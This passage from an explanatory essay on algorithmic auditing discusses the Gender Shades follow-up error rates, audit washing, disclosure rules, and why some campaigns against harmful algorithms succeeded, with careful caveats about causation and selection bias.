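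| Universities | Often unclear, though the creators of an image dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, withdrew it after an audit |

Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists had the most effect. That ranking partly reflects how visible each domain's work is. The journalism they studied came from ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent investigative outlets, which publish their findings. A consultant who persuades a client to fix a hiring tool before launch may be contractually barred from mentioning it, so researchers would not see the effect.

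It is also hard to attribute a change to a single audit. HireVue stopped using facial analysis in its assessments after ORCAA's review, but EPIC had already complained about the company to the Federal Trade Commission. The review, the complaint, or both could have prompted the decision.

### Gender Shades, 15 months later

Comparing audited companies with unaudited ones can help separate an audit's effect from other causes. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) made this comparison in *Actionable Auditing* for Gender Shades, an audit of software that labels faces as male or female. Buolamwini had led that audit, so she was assessing the effect of her own work.

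The Gender Shades team borrowed a procedure from computer security, where researchers warn a company about a flaw before they publish it. In December 2017 the team sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ a version of the paper that did not name the companies. It published the findings, with the companies named, in February 2018. IBM released new software after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190.

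In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the new versions. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table shows how often each product misclassified gender.

| Company | In the first audit? | Everyone, May 2017 | Everyone, August 2018 | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.3% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
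| Face++ | Yes | 10.0% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

In 2018, Amazon's and Kairos's software made errors about as often as the three named companies' software had in 2017. We would expect this pattern if publicity had pushed the named companies to improve. The named companies could not have improved by training their software on the test portraits, because the researchers had not yet shared the portraits with anyone.

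The pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the audit caused the improvement. Without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell how much they improved over the same period. If Amazon's error rate for darker women had been 50 per cent in 2017, it would have fallen by almost 19 points without an audit, more than IBM's fall of about 18.

Gender Shades, the first audit, named companies chosen partly for their market share rather than at random, and large companies may have had more money to spend on improvements or may already have been planning them. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its face recognition technology, and Kairos partly because it had discussed Gender Shades in public. Kairos therefore knew about the audit, which makes it a poor example of a company the audit did not reach. With only five companies, the plans of one or two could also account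 for much of the difference.

Later evidence makes a causal effect more plausible but suggests that it was narrow. By the time of *Saving Face* (2020), Amazon had also undergone a public audit and updated its software. On a new set of photographs, the gaps between groups for both Amazon and Microsoft were smallest in gender labelling, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if the companies had simply improved at everything, but gender labelling may also be easier than the other tasks. The paper warns that public audits may lead companies to fix only what auditors have tested.

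An experiment could better measure the effect of publicly naming audited products. Researchers could audit 40 products, name 20 of them at random immediately, and retest all 40 before naming the rest. But they would have to keep quiet about known faults for several months, which would be hard to defend for software that police use to identify suspects.

### Audit washing

If publicity can push a company to improve its software, a favourable audit can reduce the pressure to improve. This danger is known as audit washing, and it can arise without any false statement if a company commissions an audit on a question where it expects a good result, then publishes the conclusion without the method.

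A company can also exaggerate an auditor's independence. When the researchers from Northeastern University presented their audit of Pymetrics at a leading conference, many members of that research community signed an open letter objecting to the company's marketing. According to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, Pymetrics had promoted the work as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit", although it had paid for the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The label was defensible for the Northeastern team's part of the work, because they had neither built nor bought the software, but readers would not guess from it that Pymetrics employees had helped write the paper.

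Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that current approaches to auditing can do harm. They say that internal audits easily become "safety-washing", and that external audits are better but need credible standards, which industry cannot supply on its own. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, describes a fast-developing industry around AI audits, which may increase the incentive to offer weak ones.

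Auditors disagree about whether the law should define an audit. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 47 per cent wanted regulation to define exactly what an audit involves, while 53 per cent preferred standards and guidance. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an audit firm, feared that a law requiring undefined "audits" would attract disingenuous businesses, while Cathy O'Neil feared that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly. New York's hiring law gives some support to both concerns, because it prescribes a narrow set of statistics and still left practitioners arguing over who counts as a legitimate auditor.

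Compulsory disclosure may be more useful than a definition, since readers could then compare what an auditor examined with what the company claims. O'Neil told the researchers that she could not demand disclosure because clients would not hire her. A legal duty to disclose would solve this problem, because clients could not avoid it by choosing another auditor. The duty would have to cover the method as well as the result, and New York's experience suggests it would also need enforcement. Nobody can say how common audit washing is until more reports are public.

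### What successful audits have in common

Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's effect does not depend mainly on its timing or the type of auditor. A company may fail to act on a fault that an internal auditor finds before launch, or on a serious finding that an outsider publishes. Audits were more effective when they had a specific target and demand, and allies who could press the demand, such as a regulator, a court or an organised group of affected people.

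*The Fall of an Algorithm* examines 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm, not all of which involved an audit, and finds that the organisations responsible had abandoned 24 of the systems. The campaigns tended to pass through six phases: discovery of the problem, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue with the owner, a decision, and the algorithm's "death". Whether and how quickly a campaign succeeded depended on factors such as how much the public knew about the system, how visible the criticism was, and what the law required.

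In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. One of them asked the state to return to human assessments, and nobody there could explain why the algorithm had reduced that person's hours. Diagnosing the problem was not enough, because officials resisted change. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after campaigners had drawn press attention to it and a court had ruled it invalid.

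The cost of the remedy probably also matters. Twitter stopped cropping most image previews by algorithm after outside researchers and its own staff had confirmed the racial bias, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025). Showing the whole picture cost the company little. Uber, which would have had to pay drivers more, rejected the audit of its pay. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but *The Fall of an Algorithm* also suggests that owners had undisclosed reasons, such as financial forecasts.

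All these lessons come from unrepresentative cases. *The Fall of an Algorithm* selected its cases partly because enough public material existed to reconstruct events, so 24 out of 40 is not a general success rate. It includes failed campaigns, which allows some comparison, but only those that somebody had written about. *Can AI be Auditable?* uses Twitter and Gender Shades as examples of auditing done well, and acknowledges that most audits are internal and that their results are not always known.

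Audits can look far more effective than they are when newspapers are more likely to report the successful ones. Suppose ten of 100 audits lead to a change, and newspapers report eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90. A researcher who works from press reports will find 17 audits, eight of them successful, and calculate a success rate of 47 per cent instead of 10 per cent. The researcher may also conclude that press coverage makes audits succeed, although in this example the changes happened before the coverage.

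A public register could correct much of this if auditors had to enter each audit before they knew the result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Researchers could then ask each auditee a year or two later what it had changed. Users who test an app on impulse would rarely register first, so the register would still miss many informal audits.
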